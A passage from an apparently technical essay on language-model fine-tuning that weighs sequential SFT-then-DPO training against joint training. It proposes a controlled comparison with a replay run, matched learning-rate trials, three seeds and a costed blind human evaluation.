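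The reasons for combining data also differ between the two kinds of training. In the mathematics experiments, the demonstrations and the rewards both favored correct solutions to the same problems, so forgetting was a minor concern when SFT came first. With human data, the demonstrations might teach short answers while annotators reward long ones. Joint training is meant for such conflicts, and a mathematics benchmark can't measure how well it handles them.

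Fernando and colleagues' experiment addresses the question more directly, but does not settle it because of its baseline and judge. A better test would start from one base model and one fixed set of data, such as the 2,500 demonstrations and 11,190 comparisons in the \$10,000 example. The compared responses would come from an SFT model trained on those demonstrations, so that the two datasets have a similar style. The same SFT model could be the reference in every run.

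| Run | First | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | SFT | DPO |
| Sequential with replay | SFT | DPO, with some batches of demonstrations |
| Joint | ALRIGHT from the base model | Nothing further |

The run with replay would separate two explanations for any benefit of joint training. If it does as well as joint training, the benefit comes from continuing to train on the demonstrations, and the developer can keep the practical advantages of producing an SFT model first. If joint training does better than the runs with and without replay, the developer has a reason to combine the data from the beginning.

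Each run should make the same number of passes over each dataset. The developer should give every method the same number of learning-rate trials, with separate rates for SFT and DPO, and choose all checkpoints by the same rule. Repeating each run with three random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

People who don't know which model wrote which answer should judge the results. The developer should separately measure a behaviour that only the demonstrations teach, such as obeying length limits. Comparing each pair of methods on 500 prompts would take 1,500 judgments for one seed and cost about \$1,000 at \$0.67 each. Each comparison would have a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to detect a win rate of 55 per cent, and more than small enough to detect an advantage as large as the one in GPT-4 Turbo's judgments.
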